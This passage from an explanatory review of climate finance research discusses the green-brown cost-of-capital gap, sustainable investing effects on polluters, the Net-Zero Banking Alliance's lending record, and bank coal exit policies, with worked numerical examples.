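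On these numbers, green divisions' lower cost of capital accounts for 0.67 of the 0.78 percentage points between green and brown divisions. If the comparison counts only green divisions' figures from after 2016, the brown premium is 0.16 percentage points. That would reduce the value of the earlier example project from 105.9 to 104.6, and the company would still build it because it costs 100.

The evidence for this split is thin. It rests on 193 figures from at most 28 companies, and the cost of capital for the neutral divisions may itself have moved. The company-wide data cannot confirm the split or rule it out, because they show the difference between two halves of the sample while interest rates were changing for both. The distinction still matters to anyone who wants to shrink an industry, since cheaper capital for wind farms hurts coal and oil only to the extent that the new electricity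 displaces them.

### Why the gap is so much larger than the divestment estimate

A gap of one percentage point is more than 200 times the 0.44 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated for divestment. Some of the difference comes from how much money is assumed to move. Berk and van Binsbergen assumed that 2% of wealth leaves dirty companies, whereas Gormsen and colleagues cite a count in which sustainable funds manage about 25% of the world's professionally managed assets. Putting 25% into the divestment formula raises the result to about 7 basis points. If only a tenth of the remaining wealth were also free to buy what the sustainable funds sold, the cost of equity would rise by roughly 70 basis points. Equity accounts for about 70% of the average listed company's cost of capital, so the total cost of capital would rise by about 50 basis points.

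Investors' tastes could therefore explain half the gap, but only on two generous assumptions. The first is especially doubtful, since many sustainable funds still hold some brown shares, though fewer than the market does.

Chang and Hong (2026), in *Impact Trickles Down*, offer a theoretical reason why studies of individual companies may understate the effect of divestment. In their model, the most productive polluters avoid cleaning up by outbidding other firms for investors who care only about profit. Divestment by other investors seems to have no effect on these polluters, but its effects spread to less productive firms. The model may be right, but it concerns divestment's total effect on pollution and does not explain a gap between green and brown firms' cost of capital.

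Gormsen and colleagues did not try to identify a single cause of the gap, and in slides from December 2025 they still list investors' tastes, risk and managers' views as possible explanations. But the gap hardly changes when they allow for ordinary financial risk or compare companies within the same sector and year, so it is not simply a contrast between safe software firms and risky oil firms.

Transition risk is harder to dismiss, because the usual measures of risk may not capture it. *The Network Origins of the Carbon Risk Premium*, a 2026 conference paper, provides some support for it. It uses the implied cost of capital, the discount rate at which a company's forecast cash flows add up to its market value. This rate was 2.24 percentage points higher for the fifth of companies most exposed to carbon through their suppliers and customers than for the least exposed fifth.

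Expected climate policy overlaps with this risk, because managers may add a margin for uncertainty about a future carbon tax. The gap opened just after the Paris Agreement, when governments and investors became more concerned about the climate, so its timing cannot separate their effects. The correlation of 0.95 between the gap and the money in sustainable funds cannot separate them either, because any two quantities that climb steadily after 2016 will be closely correlated.

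The study does not measure subsidies, such as guaranteed electricity prices and cheap public loans, which make income from renewable energy safer. The European Central Bank has also supported greener companies by buying their bonds, but this cannot be the main cause of the gap, which is also present among US companies.

Banks are unlikely to have produced the gap alone. If debt makes up 30% of the cost of capital, lenders would have to charge brown companies over three percentage points more than green ones to create a one-point gap overall. The published results do not separate the cost of debt from the cost of equity. They would also miss loan refusals, since a manager has no interest rate to report for a loan the bank refused.

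The remaining explanation is managers' beliefs, which probably matter more than finance theory suggests. Energy regulators, who generally use standard formulas, gave green divisions no discount, so companies that did must have used their own judgement. Academic research would not have constrained them much, because estimates across 19 papers of the extra return that investors require from brown firms range from minus 7.1 to plus 3.8 percentage points. Companies also cut the minimum return they required from green divisions by far more than the cost of capital can justify. Gormsen and colleagues suggest that managers had come to see green projects as less risky, or wanted to expand into them for ideological reasons.

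A gap based on companies' beliefs about their cost of capital can still change what they build, but it could close if company leaders changed their minds. The data end in mid-2023. Even a gap of two percentage points would be far too small to replace climate policy. Gormsen and colleagues cite estimates that it would take a gap of 6 to 10 points to match a carbon tax of $50 to $100 a ton.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Capital Misallocation to ESG Investments with an Environmental Focus* (2026) treats the gap as the result of investors' dislike of brown assets, and estimates that it cost the United States between $98 billion and $196 billion in output from 2016 to 2023. The paper accepts in a footnote that the gap could equally come from risk, regulation or something else, and argues that the loss is the same whatever the cause. But the cause matters, because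 a higher required return on brown projects is not a waste of capital if they really are riskier. The estimate also leaves out the value of avoided emissions.

### When dearer capital makes a polluter dirtier

*Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) argues that if campaigners did raise the cost of capital for polluters, the polluters would emit more for each dollar of sales. Cleaner production usually requires new equipment that pays off slowly, while running an old plant or cutting back on pollution control brings in cash at once.

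Their model values a project at C/(r − g), where C is next year's cash flow, r the cost of capital and g the rate at which the cash flow grows. For a cement maker with a cost of capital of 7%, an old kiln that yields 7 a year with no growth is worth 7/0.07, or 100. A cleaner kiln that yields 4 in the first year, growing by 3% a year, is worth 4/(0.07 − 0.03), also 100. If the cost of capital rises to 8%, the old kiln is worth 87.5 and the cleaner one only 80, so the company keeps the old one. If it falls to 6%, the cleaner kiln is worth 133 and the old one 117, so the company chooses the cleaner one.

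Green companies have little room to raise or lower their emissions. In 2021 the insurer Travelers emitted 33,477 tons of carbon, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted 5.1 million. Eliminating Travelers' emissions would reduce carbon by less than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta.

To test the argument, Hartzmark and Shue took companies' emissions from 2002 to 2020, divided them by revenue and sorted the companies into fifths. The brownest fifth averaged 1,308 tons per million dollars of revenue and the greenest fifth about 5. Changes in the cost of capital caused by sustainable investors are too hard to isolate, so the study looked at how companies responded to other financial shocks:

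- When a brown company's implied cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tons per million dollars of revenue.
- When a brown company fell into financial distress, its emissions rose by about 40 to 75 tons per million.
- When investors developed a stronger taste for dividends, which pushes up the share prices of companies that pay them, brown companies with high dividends cut their emissions by 43 tons per million more than other brown companies did.

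Green companies barely responded to any of these shocks. The dividend test is the cleverest, because changes in investors' demand for dividends have little to do with how well a particular cement works is running. Companies also cut overall capital spending when their cost of capital rose, which fits the proposed mechanism, though no comprehensive data exist on spending to reduce emissions.

The effects are small relative to brown companies' starting levels. An increase of 6.2 tons on 1,308 is less than 0.5%, and even distress adds only about 3% to 6%. Hartzmark and Shue also measure emissions per dollar of revenue, not total emissions, and they acknowledge that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would shrink a company and its total emissions. A modest rise might too. By Gormsen and colleagues' figures, a company whose cost of capital is one percentage point higher invests 0.7 percentage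 points less each year. If output falls in line with capital, that slightly outweighs the increase in emissions per dollar. The comparison is rough because both effects grow over time.

Dividing emissions by revenue causes another problem. If the price of cement or oil falls, a company's revenue drops and its emissions per dollar rise, even if it makes the same product in the same way. An industry's shares often do badly in years when its product prices are low. Hartzmark and Shue found larger effects over five years than over one, which is evidence against a brief distortion, but prices can stay low for years. The tests based on the implied cost of capital and on dividends are less affected by this problem.

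The study also excludes emissions from customers' use of a product, which make up most of an oil company's total. It is therefore more informative about cement and steel, where cleaner methods exist, than about coal mining, where the climate goal is to close the mines.

The main disagreement with Gormsen and colleagues is over how a company applies a higher cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue assume that it raises the rate equally for all of a brown company's projects. If the cement maker instead faced 8% for the old kiln and still 7% for the cleaner one, it would choose the cleaner one, which would be worth 100 compared with 87.5 for the old one. The investor slides show that some of the largest energy companies set separate rates. Hartzmark and Shue's argument holds for the many other companies that use a single rate.

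Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds gave brown companies little reason to clean up in the hope of winning investors back. The funds favoured companies that made large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easiest for companies that emit very little, but did not increase their holdings of brown companies that made the same percentage cuts. They also avoided whole industries in favour of others that make no substitute for their products. For example, they held crop producers at 25% of their market weight and insurance companies at 232%.

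### Selling the plant instead of cleaning it

A company under pressure can also sell its dirtiest plants. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) used US Environmental Protection Agency data to follow industrial plants through such sales. Companies tended to sell polluting plants after an environmental incident drew attention. The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure and had supply relationships or joint ventures with the sellers, so a seller could keep doing business with a plant it had sold.

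Pollution did not fall after the sales, either in total or relative to production. The sellers still gained higher ESG ratings and lower compliance costs, and they promoted their environmental policies on later earnings calls. Duchin and colleagues found most of these patterns only in sales of polluting plants, not clean ones, which suggests that environmental pressure caused them. The study covers industrial pollution in general, so the results may not apply exactly to greenhouse gases.

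The finding also complicates the evidence from earnings calls, because Gormsen and colleagues sort companies by their environmental rating, and a company can improve its rating by selling a dirty plant even if the plant's emissions don't change. Some of the companies that report cheap capital may therefore have sold polluting plants instead of cutting emissions. Neither study tests this. Pressure from investors and lenders on a plant's present owner is not enough to close it if a buyer can still finance the purchase.

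## What banks did with their lending after joining net-zero alliances

Whoever buys a polluting plant usually needs a loan, and banks supply most of the new money that fossil fuel companies raise from outsiders. A promise by large banks to clean up their lending therefore had more potential than a university's decision to sell shares. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), which collected such promises, had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) estimates that the members in its sample accounted for more than 60% of all bank lending in Europe, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen assumed that investors with only 2% of wealth would divest. After joining, the banks in the sample lent to polluting industries much as other banks did.

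### What a member promised

The UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI) convened the alliance. A bank joined when its chief executive signed a statement, which UNEP FI summarises. The bank agreed to:

- bring the emissions from its loans and investments into line with a path to net zero by 2050, when the world would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits
- set targets for 2030 and 2050 within 18 months, starting with the sectors that produced most of the emissions in its portfolio
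- set targets for further sectors within 36 months
- publish its figures every year

The alliance named nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, power generation, cement and steel. Members agreed to draw up a transition plan within 12 months of setting their targets (UNEP FI, 2024). The targets had to fit a 1.5°C limit on global warming until members voted to drop that rule (ESG Today, *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*).

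The targets applied to financed emissions, which a bank can reduce without lending less. Suppose a steelmaker emits 10 million tonnes a year and a bank provides 10% of its funding. The bank's financed emissions are 1 million tonnes. They fall to 700,000 if the bank reduces its share of the funding to 7% or the steelmaker reduces its emissions to 7 million tonnes. They also fall to 700,000 if the steelmaker keeps emitting 10 million tonnes but raises enough money elsewhere that the bank's unchanged loan is only 7% of its funding.

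BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, objected at the launch that members did not have to start reducing their fossil fuel finance immediately. According to UNEP FI's *NZBA Commitment Statement* (2021), banks could also depart from the guidelines if they explained why. Under the original guidelines, members could exclude capital markets work, such as selling a client's bonds to investors, from their targets. A bank could therefore replace an oil company's loan with a bond issue, collect a fee and report lower financed emissions.

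Enforcement was weak. The alliance could remove a bank that failed to report its progress, but Sastry and colleagues found no clear penalty for a bank that reported missing its targets. Canary Media made the same criticism in *Net-Zero Banking Alliance's carbon commitment*. Some bankers had never regarded the promises as binding. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, wrote in his 2024 letter to shareholders that the bank would use the word "commitment" more sparingly and separate aspirations from binding obligations.

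### Members and non-members compared

Most research on banks and climate uses syndicated loans because commercial databases cover them well, but these loans make up less than 15% of European banks' lending. Sastry and colleagues used AnaCredit, the European Central Bank's register of loans to companies in the euro area. It records the amount and interest rate of loans to every company that owes a bank more than €25,000. The study covers 331 banking groups from September 2018 to September 2023. Of these, 34 joined the alliance, 27 of them in 2021, and 24 had set sector targets by the end of the period.

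The banks that joined were much larger than the rest, with average assets of €446 billion compared with about €30 billion. Before the alliance existed, they put 1.4% of their worldwide lending into mining (here including oil and gas extraction as well as coal and metal ores), compared with 0.5% for other banks. In a simple comparison of members with non-members, a difference between big and small banks could therefore look like an effect of the pledge.

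The study uses a triple-difference design, which adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose that after a bank joins, its lending to the sectors it has targeted falls from 100 to 96, while its lending to other sectors rises from 100 to 102. The gap of 6 might come from the pledge or from weaker demand for loans in the targeted sectors. If non-members' lending falls from 100 to 97 in the targeted sectors and rises from 100 to 103 in the others, their gap is also 6, and the estimated effect of the pledge is zero. The design also removes the effect of anything that makes a large bank's lending grow more slowly than a small bank's in every sector.

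In its strictest version, the study looks only at companies that borrow from several banks at once. If a power company wants less credit this year, it wants less from all its banks, so a member that cuts its loan by more than the others has probably decided to do so. That version gives these results for banks that joined:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of joining | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
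| Lending to targeted sectors | +1.2% | −2.7% to +5.1% |
| Lending to mining | −0.9% | −13% to +12% |
| Interest rate, targeted sectors | −2 basis points | −8 to +5 |
| Interest rate, mining | +24 basis points | −7 to +55 |

The study's estimate for targeted sectors is precise enough to rule out an extra lending cut of even 2.7% over the whole period. A bank that wanted to halve its financed emissions between 2021 and 2030 purely by lending less would have to cut its lending by more than 7% a year. The estimate for mining is much less precise, because few companies in the euro area mine or drill. Less than a quarter of euro-area banks' mining loans go to borrowers inside the area.

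Sastry and colleagues therefore turned to a second set of supervisory data, on each bank's worldwide lending by sector. Members' lending to mining did not fall relative to that of other banks, and the study rules out a relative cut of more than about 4%. These data do not distinguish coal mines from copper mines or show whether two banks lend to the same company.

Both datasets measure outstanding loans, which can take years to be repaid, so a bank that had stopped making new loans might show little change by 2023. But members kept taking on new clients. After joining, they were about 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to start lending to a company in a sector they had targeted, and only 0.9 points more likely to end a relationship with one.

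The energy crisis of 2022 is a more serious complication. Soaring prices left European power companies needing large emergency credit lines. Large banks were best placed to provide them, and most large banks were alliance members. Their lending to a targeted sector might therefore not have fallen even if they had meant to reduce it. Comparing loans to the same borrower does not solve this, since a power company in trouble is likely to go to its biggest bank. The crisis cannot explain the results in every sector, but it is a reason to read the study as a finding about the alliance's first two years.

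Members might also have met their targets by lending to cleaner companies within a sector. Sastry and colleagues tested this for electricity, using project finance, in which a bank lends to a company set up to build one wind farm or power station. They identified renewable projects by searching project names for words such as "solar" and "wind" in several languages, and found no significant increase after banks joined. This is weak evidence either way, because with controls for the banks' characteristics, the plausible effects range from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about 60%.

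Joining coincided with better ESG ratings. Members' overall MSCI ratings rose by an average of 0.6 of a notch after April 2021 (one notch is the step from AA to AAA), and their environmental scores rose by 0.77 on a scale of 1 to 10. Sastry and colleagues see this as a benefit of joining, but they calculated the increase only for members, so it may partly reflect a general rise in banks' ratings. Rachedi (2025), in discussion slides for *Business as Usual*, asked why every bank had not joined if a pledge brought better ratings and required no change in lending. One possible answer is that a pledge exposes a bank to criticism and lawsuits, a risk that mattered more as political opposition to the alliance grew.

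### How all banks can shift without the pledges mattering

Studies can find no difference between members and non-members even when both groups have changed their lending. In an earlier version of their paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that banks had reduced credit to the sectors they targeted, but no more than banks without a pledge. Rachedi noted that mining's share of lending fell at both kinds of bank. He suggested that the banks might be "greenhushing", or cutting their exposure without advertising it.

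Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*, found that large banks worldwide shifted new lending toward lower-emission industries, whether or not they had signed a climate initiative. They studied 59 banks that took part in nearly 40% of syndicated loans between 2015 and 2022. They ranked industries in each country by emissions per unit of output and tracked the average rank of each bank's new loans. Signing made no robust difference to the decline in that average, to the share of loans that went to the dirtiest tenth of industries, or to the length of those loans.

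Hale and colleagues mainly tested three initiatives other than the NZBA: the UN principles for responsible investment, the UN principles for responsible banking, and a scheme for disclosing climate risks. They tested net-zero pledges only as an additional check, which also showed no effect. Few banks abstained, since 48 of the 59 had signed more than one initiative, so the study relies largely on comparing banks that signed at different times. It also assigns the same emissions to every company in an industry, so it would miss a bank that moved its lending from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one in the same country.

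Several factors could have reduced lending to oil and coal companies both at banks that signed pledges and at those that didn't. The companies may have asked for fewer loans, climate policy may have made them look riskier, and supervisors had begun to ask all large banks about their exposure. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups removes these shared causes, so it can show no effect of the pledges even when every bank's lending is getting greener.

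The comparison would also miss any influence the pledges had on banks that did not make them. If an alliance of the largest lenders persuaded smaller banks that coal was a bad business, both groups would cut back and the estimated effect would be zero. Neither study can rule this out. But capital substitution cannot explain the result, because it would have made the estimated effect too large.

The general shift was also smaller than it sounds. Hale and colleagues measure the mix of industries a bank lends to, and a bank can improve that mix by lending more to software companies without lending less to oil companies. Allman and colleagues found that the financed emissions of the average bank's new syndicated loans rose after the Paris Agreement until 2021, then fell sharply from 2022.

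Allman and colleagues also show that banks can reduce the emissions they finance without a pledge. The energy-heavy banks that cut the financed emissions of their new loans did so by taking on fewer new energy clients, and those they did take on emitted less per dollar of revenue. The result held when Allman and colleagues controlled for banks' voluntary climate commitments, and when they looked only at borrowers in countries without a carbon price.

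The size of that cut is much less certain than a figure of about 20% makes it look. The study measures financed emissions as a logarithm, and dividing the estimated fall of 1.516 by the average of 7.642 gives 19.8%, which is not the percentage fall in tonnes. A fall of 1.516 in a natural logarithm would normally mean a drop of nearly four-fifths. That is unreliable too, because a bank that makes no new energy loans in a year counts as zero on this scale. If one bank in eight went from a typical value of 12 to zero and the rest changed nothing, the average would fall by 1.5.

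The collapse in oil prices between 2014 and 2016 may also explain part of the change. It happened just before and during the study's switch from its "before" period to its "after" period, and small oil companies looking for their first loan from a bank would have suffered most. Banks with many energy clients would have been affected more than others, whatever their views on the climate.

### Earlier pledges with a larger effect

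A smaller group of banks did treat polluters differently after making a climate commitment. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2026) used data on 2,216 companies worldwide to study what happened to the borrowers of 27 banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) between 2015 and 2018. The SBTi, founded by four environmental and business organisations, approves companies' emissions targets.

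Kacperczyk and Peydró count a company as connected to a bank if it borrowed from that bank between 2000 and 2012, well before any pledge. They treat the bank's later decision to join the SBTi as an outside shock to those companies. They then compare how the gap between high and low emitters changed after the pledge among connected companies with how it changed among other companies.

For a connected company with emissions one standard deviation higher (about 15 times as many tonnes), total debt fell by 5.5% relative to similar unconnected companies. In the smaller sample that separates types of debt, bank debt fell by 10.4% and other debt did not change significantly. The bank debt figure includes loans from every bank, so other banks replaced at most some of the missing credit.

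A separate test compared banks' decisions about the same borrower in the same quarter. Banks with a pledge became less likely to take part in loans to high emitters. A bank's typical chance of lending to a given company in a given quarter was about 12%, and for banks with a pledge, a borrower's higher emissions reduced that chance by about 1.5 percentage points. Banks that took part lent as much as before.

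High emitters connected to these banks reduced their capital spending by about 4% and their total assets by about 2%, relative to the comparison companies. In the one-year test, emissions at the average connected company fell by a surprisingly large 29%. But emissions at the high emitters, which had lost credit, did not fall any further than at cleaner connected companies, over one year or up to three. The high emitters' environmental ratings still improved. Kacperczyk and Peydró trace the improvement mainly to a part of the rating that rewards awareness of green business opportunities, and see it as a sign of greenwashing.

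The evidence that the pledges caused these changes has weaknesses. When Kacperczyk and Peydró compare companies within narrowly defined industries, the effect on total debt is similar in size but no longer statistically significant. The SBTi's early rules also dealt mainly with banks' own operations, such as their offices and electricity, and the SBTi did not complete a framework for loans until 2022. Kacperczyk and Peydró reply that several of the banks applied their pledge to lending from the start. They cite ING, which announced in 2018 that it would steer its €500 billion loan book towards the Paris goals. The SBTi pledge may therefore have been a sign that a bank was already changing, often because large investors owned its shares.

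They explain the contrast with the NZBA by suggesting that an early, unusual promise meant more than one that nearly every large bank had made. A simpler explanation is also possible, because BBVA, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, ING and Société Générale appear in both studies. These banks may have already dropped some high emitters by 2018, when the euro-area data begin. If so, Sastry and colleagues would have treated the reduced lending as the baseline, and joining the NZBA three years later may have added nothing to the banks' existing policy.

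### What polluters pay to borrow

A bank that keeps a polluting client can still charge it more. Researchers usually measure this with the loan spread, the margin a borrower pays above a benchmark interest rate. A review by Allman and colleagues cites two studies that found a premium. Delis, de Greiff and Ongena found that US banks charge fossil fuel companies higher spreads, particularly where climate rules are strict. Ehlers, Packer and de Greiff found that companies with high direct emissions paid a small premium after the Paris Agreement, and that banks with a green reputation charged no more for carbon than other banks did.

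The available estimates of the effect on high emitters' interest rates are tiny. Altavilla and colleagues, whose work Sastry and colleagues cite, used the same euro-area register and found that banks with SBTi pledges charged 1.55 basis points more to companies whose emissions intensity was one standard deviation higher. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that interest costs for high emitters connected to pledging banks rose by 2% of their average, which would be 8 basis points for a company that pays 4%.

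To see how little this changes, take the earlier example of a company that gets 40% of its funds from lenders at 4%, and has a project that costs 100 and is worth 105.9:

| Rise in the lenders' rate | Rise in the cost of capital | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 basis points | 0.6 basis points | 105.9 |
| 8 basis points | 3.2 basis points | 105.7 |
| 55 basis points | 22 basis points | 104.1 |
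| About 190 basis points | About 75 basis points | 100 |

The third row uses the largest increase for mining companies that Sastry and colleagues could not rule out. Even with that increase, the project would be well worth building. A loan premium is also income for the bank that collects it, so a premium that more than covers the extra risk attracts other lenders to the industry.

Bond investors seem to take the risk of stranded assets more seriously than banks do. An asset is stranded if it loses its value earlier than its owner expected, as an oil field would if climate policy stopped the owner from selling the oil. Allman and colleagues report that Beyene and co-authors (2025) found this risk priced into bonds but not into syndicated loans.

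Bonds often run longer than loans, which may partly explain the difference. A bank whose loan falls due in five years may expect to be repaid before a strict climate law takes effect, while an investor with a 20-year bond cannot count on that. The difference gives a company with large reserves a reason to borrow from banks, and it weakens the idea that banks would restrain the industry simply by pricing its risks correctly.

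### The banks' case for keeping polluters as clients

Many banks in the alliance never intended to leave polluting industries. As Sastry and colleagues summarise the banks' position, the world still needs steel and transport, which have few substitutes, and the companies that provide them need a lot of money to become cleaner. Fossil fuel companies also account for a large share of green patents. A bank that stays can finance new equipment and press the client for a plan to become cleaner, and can still leave if the client refuses. Hartzmark and Shue found that polluters become slightly dirtier when their capital gets more expensive, which supports the case for financing these companies.

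Banks are also better placed than most shareholders to put pressure on companies. They see a client's private accounts, visit its sites and renegotiate its loans every few years. In *What role do banks play in the low carbon transition?* (Brochard, 2026), a researcher at the London School of Economics points out that banks can encourage clients to cut emissions by offering incentives and attaching conditions to loans. For example, a bank could offer a cement maker a lower interest rate for meeting an emissions target.

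If NZBA members had been doing this, their clients should have changed more than other banks' clients. Sastry and colleagues checked whether companies were more likely to obtain an SBTi-approved target after their main lender joined, and found that they were not. The test is less informative than its sample of about 1.4 million companies suggests, because fewer than 200 companies in the register had an approved target in 2023 and banks have little reason to demand one from a small business such as a bakery.

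Sastry and colleagues' second test is more useful because it measures actual pollution. The European Union's carbon market requires factories and power stations to report verified emissions, and the study matched 844 of the companies involved to their banks. Where the main lender had joined the alliance, emissions were 1.5% lower than they would otherwise have been, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 7% to an increase of about 5%. The paper says it can rule out even moderate effects, but that claim is too strong, because the data do not exclude a 7% cut, which would be a respectable achievement for a bank in two or three years.

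Allman and colleagues looked for engagement among energy companies that already had a relationship with their lead bank, where it seemed most likely. They kept each loan at its original size and tracked the borrower's emissions per dollar of revenue for three years, so financed emissions could fall only if the borrower became cleaner. At the banks with the most energy lending, these clients' financed emissions rose after the Paris Agreement relative to those at other banks, though the result is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold. Banks did not make more use of environmental conditions in loan contracts, but they did lend larger amounts to existing energy clients.

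The cuts that Allman and colleagues found affected only new clients, perhaps because banks lose much less by turning away a newcomer than by damaging a valuable existing relationship. An oil company that has borrowed from the same bank for 20 years also pays it to arrange bonds, manage cash and advise on takeovers, and it can take all this business to a rival that scrutinizes it less.

Banks' threat to withdraw credit had some force in the period that Kacperczyk and Peydró studied, since companies did not fully replace the credit they lost. But the banks gave them little reason to cut emissions. High emitters that announced their own climate targets still lost credit, and on some measures they lost more than those that had announced nothing. The banks may have disbelieved the announcements, with good reason. Still, a company deciding whether to pay for a cleaner plant could conclude that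 a public commitment would not bring its lenders back.

Some research is more favourable to engagement. Hale and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hasan and co-authors, in which clients of banks that had joined the climate disclosure scheme improved their environmental performance compared with other companies. They also cite Houston and Shan, who found that a bank's ESG score influences its borrowers' scores. The second finding is hard to interpret because the borrowers Kacperczyk and Peydró studied raised their environmental scores without cutting emissions.

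*Walking the Talk* (2025) draws on interviews with 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit and a survey of 4,719 companies in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener management and lending practices, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. This pattern does not prove that the banks influenced their borrowers' decisions, because a company already planning a green investment may seek out a bank that favors such lending. Still, a bank may have more influence over a small company with few other lenders than over an oil major with dozens.

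Large banks have become less open about what they ask of their clients. In 2025, the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) Centre at the London School of Economics assessed 36 of the world's largest banks. On average, they met only 18% of its 77 detailed criteria, according to its *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds*. Most of the banks that had updated their policies had weakened their disclosures, including those on the conditions they set for financing high-emission sectors.

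## Why bank exits from coal had larger effects

A coal exit policy covers less than a net-zero pledge, but it specifies more precisely what a bank's staff must refuse. For example, it may rule out loans for new coal power stations from a given year, regardless of what happens to the bank's financed emissions. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that these policies reduced coal companies' borrowing and led owners to close power stations sooner. This is the best evidence so far that withdrawing finance can shrink part of an industry. Two similar attempts, one aimed at a destructive form of coal mining and the other at gun dealers, online casinos and similar businesses, achieved almost nothing.

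### Scoring the rules

Green and Vallee collected 126 policy statements on coal that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021. Hardly any bank promised to stop all coal finance at once. Most policies distinguished between mining and power generation, between new sites and existing ones, and between project finance and general loans to a company.

To compare the policies, Green and Vallee listed 14 kinds of coal financing, such as a loan to an existing client to expand a mine. A bank's score is the share of the 14 that its rules prohibit. The Japanese bank MUFG ruled out financing new coal power stations for both new and existing clients. These are 2 of the 14 kinds, so its score is 0.14. Barclays refused to fund new or expanded mines and power stations. It also capped the share of revenue that a client could earn from coal at 50% in 2020, 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030. At its strictest, its policy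 scores 0.93.

Vague promises don't count toward a bank's score under this method. Wells Fargo said it would "limit and reduce" its lending to coal miners, but in their September 2024 slides, Green and Vallee count only its ban on companies that mine by removing mountaintops. The method can still overstate how strict a policy is. MUFG's policy allowed exceptions in light of a country's energy policies, and its score doesn't reflect them.

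Banks were much more willing to refuse finance for new coal power stations than to stop lending to existing clients. In 2020, 73% of banks with coal policies would not finance a new client's new coal power station. Only 15% would refuse a general loan to an existing mining client that earned at least a fifth of its revenue from coal, even though the client could spend the loan on a mine.

### A few large banks with most of the lending

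Only 74 of the 1,058 banks that financed coal companies had an exit policy that Green and Vallee could match to deals, but those 74 had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt. Large banks do most of the lending and were also the most likely to adopt a policy, perhaps because campaigners and the press watch them more closely. Bank size alone explains more than a quarter of the differences in policy strength among the main coal lenders. The 60% figure overstates how much money was about to leave, because it includes banks with weak policies, such as MUFG.

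In *Determinants of coal exit strategy in the banking industry*, Jamet, Bousquet and Masse (2023) scored the coal policies of 111 banks from 31 countries. They found that the strictness of a bank's policy followed its home country's dependence on coal and progress towards cleaner energy. The amount of coal business the bank had to lose did not predict how strict its policy would be. This makes the effect of the policies harder to measure, because if banks leave coal mainly where governments are already discouraging it, coal companies there would have borrowed less anyway.

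### Using old banking relationships to isolate the cause

Green and Vallee used a shift-share method to deal with this problem, combining each company's earlier ties to banks with those banks' later policies. They recorded which banks provided each coal company's loans and bond finance from 2009 to 2013, before banks had begun to adopt these policies. They then multiplied each bank's share of that funding by its policy score in a later year and added up the results.

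Suppose one company raised half its money through a bank whose coal policy later scored 0.93, and the rest through banks that never adopted a policy. Its exposure is 0.5 × 0.93, or about 0.47. If the bank's score were 0.14 for a second, otherwise similar company, that company's exposure would be 0.07. Neither company chose its banks with coal policies in mind, so if the first company's borrowing falls further than the second's, the policies are a plausible cause.

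The analysis compares companies of similar size in the same country and year. This controls for factors that affect them all, such as a national carbon tax or cheap local gas. The sample has 486 companies, which together produce about 75% of the world's coal, and the data run to 2021.

Green and Vallee also checked whether banks followed their own rules. When several banks had lent to the same company, those with strict policies provided less money than the others in the same year, so weak demand for loans cannot explain the difference.

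The main results compare companies whose exposure differs by one standard deviation:

| Outcome | Effect of higher exposure |
|---|---|
| New debt raised in a year | −20% |
| New debt from banks with a coal policy | −17% |
| New debt from banks without one | −7%, not statistically significant |
| New shares issued | +4%, not statistically significant |
| Total assets | −7% |
| Chance that a coal plant closes in a given year, after 2015 | +41% |

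If other banks had replaced the lost money, the third row would show an increase. The later September 2024 slides do report slightly more borrowing from non-bank lenders, but this result passes only a lenient statistical test. The databases could also have missed some private loans, so Green and Vallee read the filings of 38 listed US coal companies and found that the missing deals made up only about 1.4% of the total.

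The 20% estimate is less certain than the rest of the pattern. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 34%. The study also measures debt as the logarithm of one plus the amount, and companies raised no debt in 44% of company-years. On that scale, a fall from $500 million to nothing is a drop of 6.2 if the amounts are in millions and 13.1 if they are in thousands, so the estimated percentage depends partly on the unit.

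The two parts of the effect are safer to take separately. More exposed companies were 5.6% less likely to raise any debt in a given year, and those that borrowed raised about 9% less, though the second result is not statistically significant. Together these imply a fall in borrowing of about 14%, close to the 15% in the September slides.

Small companies and those that did little besides coal lost the most. New borrowing fell by 27% at mining companies but barely changed at power companies, even though the policies were stricter on power stations. Green and Vallee suggest that this is because power companies could still borrow to build something other than coal plants.

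The result depends heavily on a few banks. ING accounts for 37% of the weight in the estimate, although it had supplied less than 1% of coal companies' debt. If ING's old clients differed from their neighbours in some other way, such as having more foreign investors who cared about the climate, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to the banks. Exposed companies were not already borrowing less before 2014, so this is less likely, but still possible.

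### One company's credit line

CONSOL Energy, an American coal miner, shows how a company can lose funding even when new lenders appear. The September slides trace the renewal of its revolving credit line, which let it borrow, repay and borrow again up to $400 million.

| | Change in commitments |
|---|---|
| Nine banks that left, including Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase | −$282 million |
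| Existing lenders that increased their share | +$39 million |
| Five new lenders | +$103 million |
| Net change | −$140 million |

The limit therefore fell to $260 million. The newcomers were mostly small regional banks, which committed an average of $21 million each, compared with $31 million for the banks that left. Seven more lenders like these would have closed the gap, but CONSOL evidently did not find them or did not want them. In Rickman and colleagues' model of the lending network, the remaining banks can likewise take over only so much lending before they reach their own limits. A single renewal is not enough to tell how much of the cut came from exit policies and how much from ordinary doubts about coal.

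### From less borrowing to closed power stations

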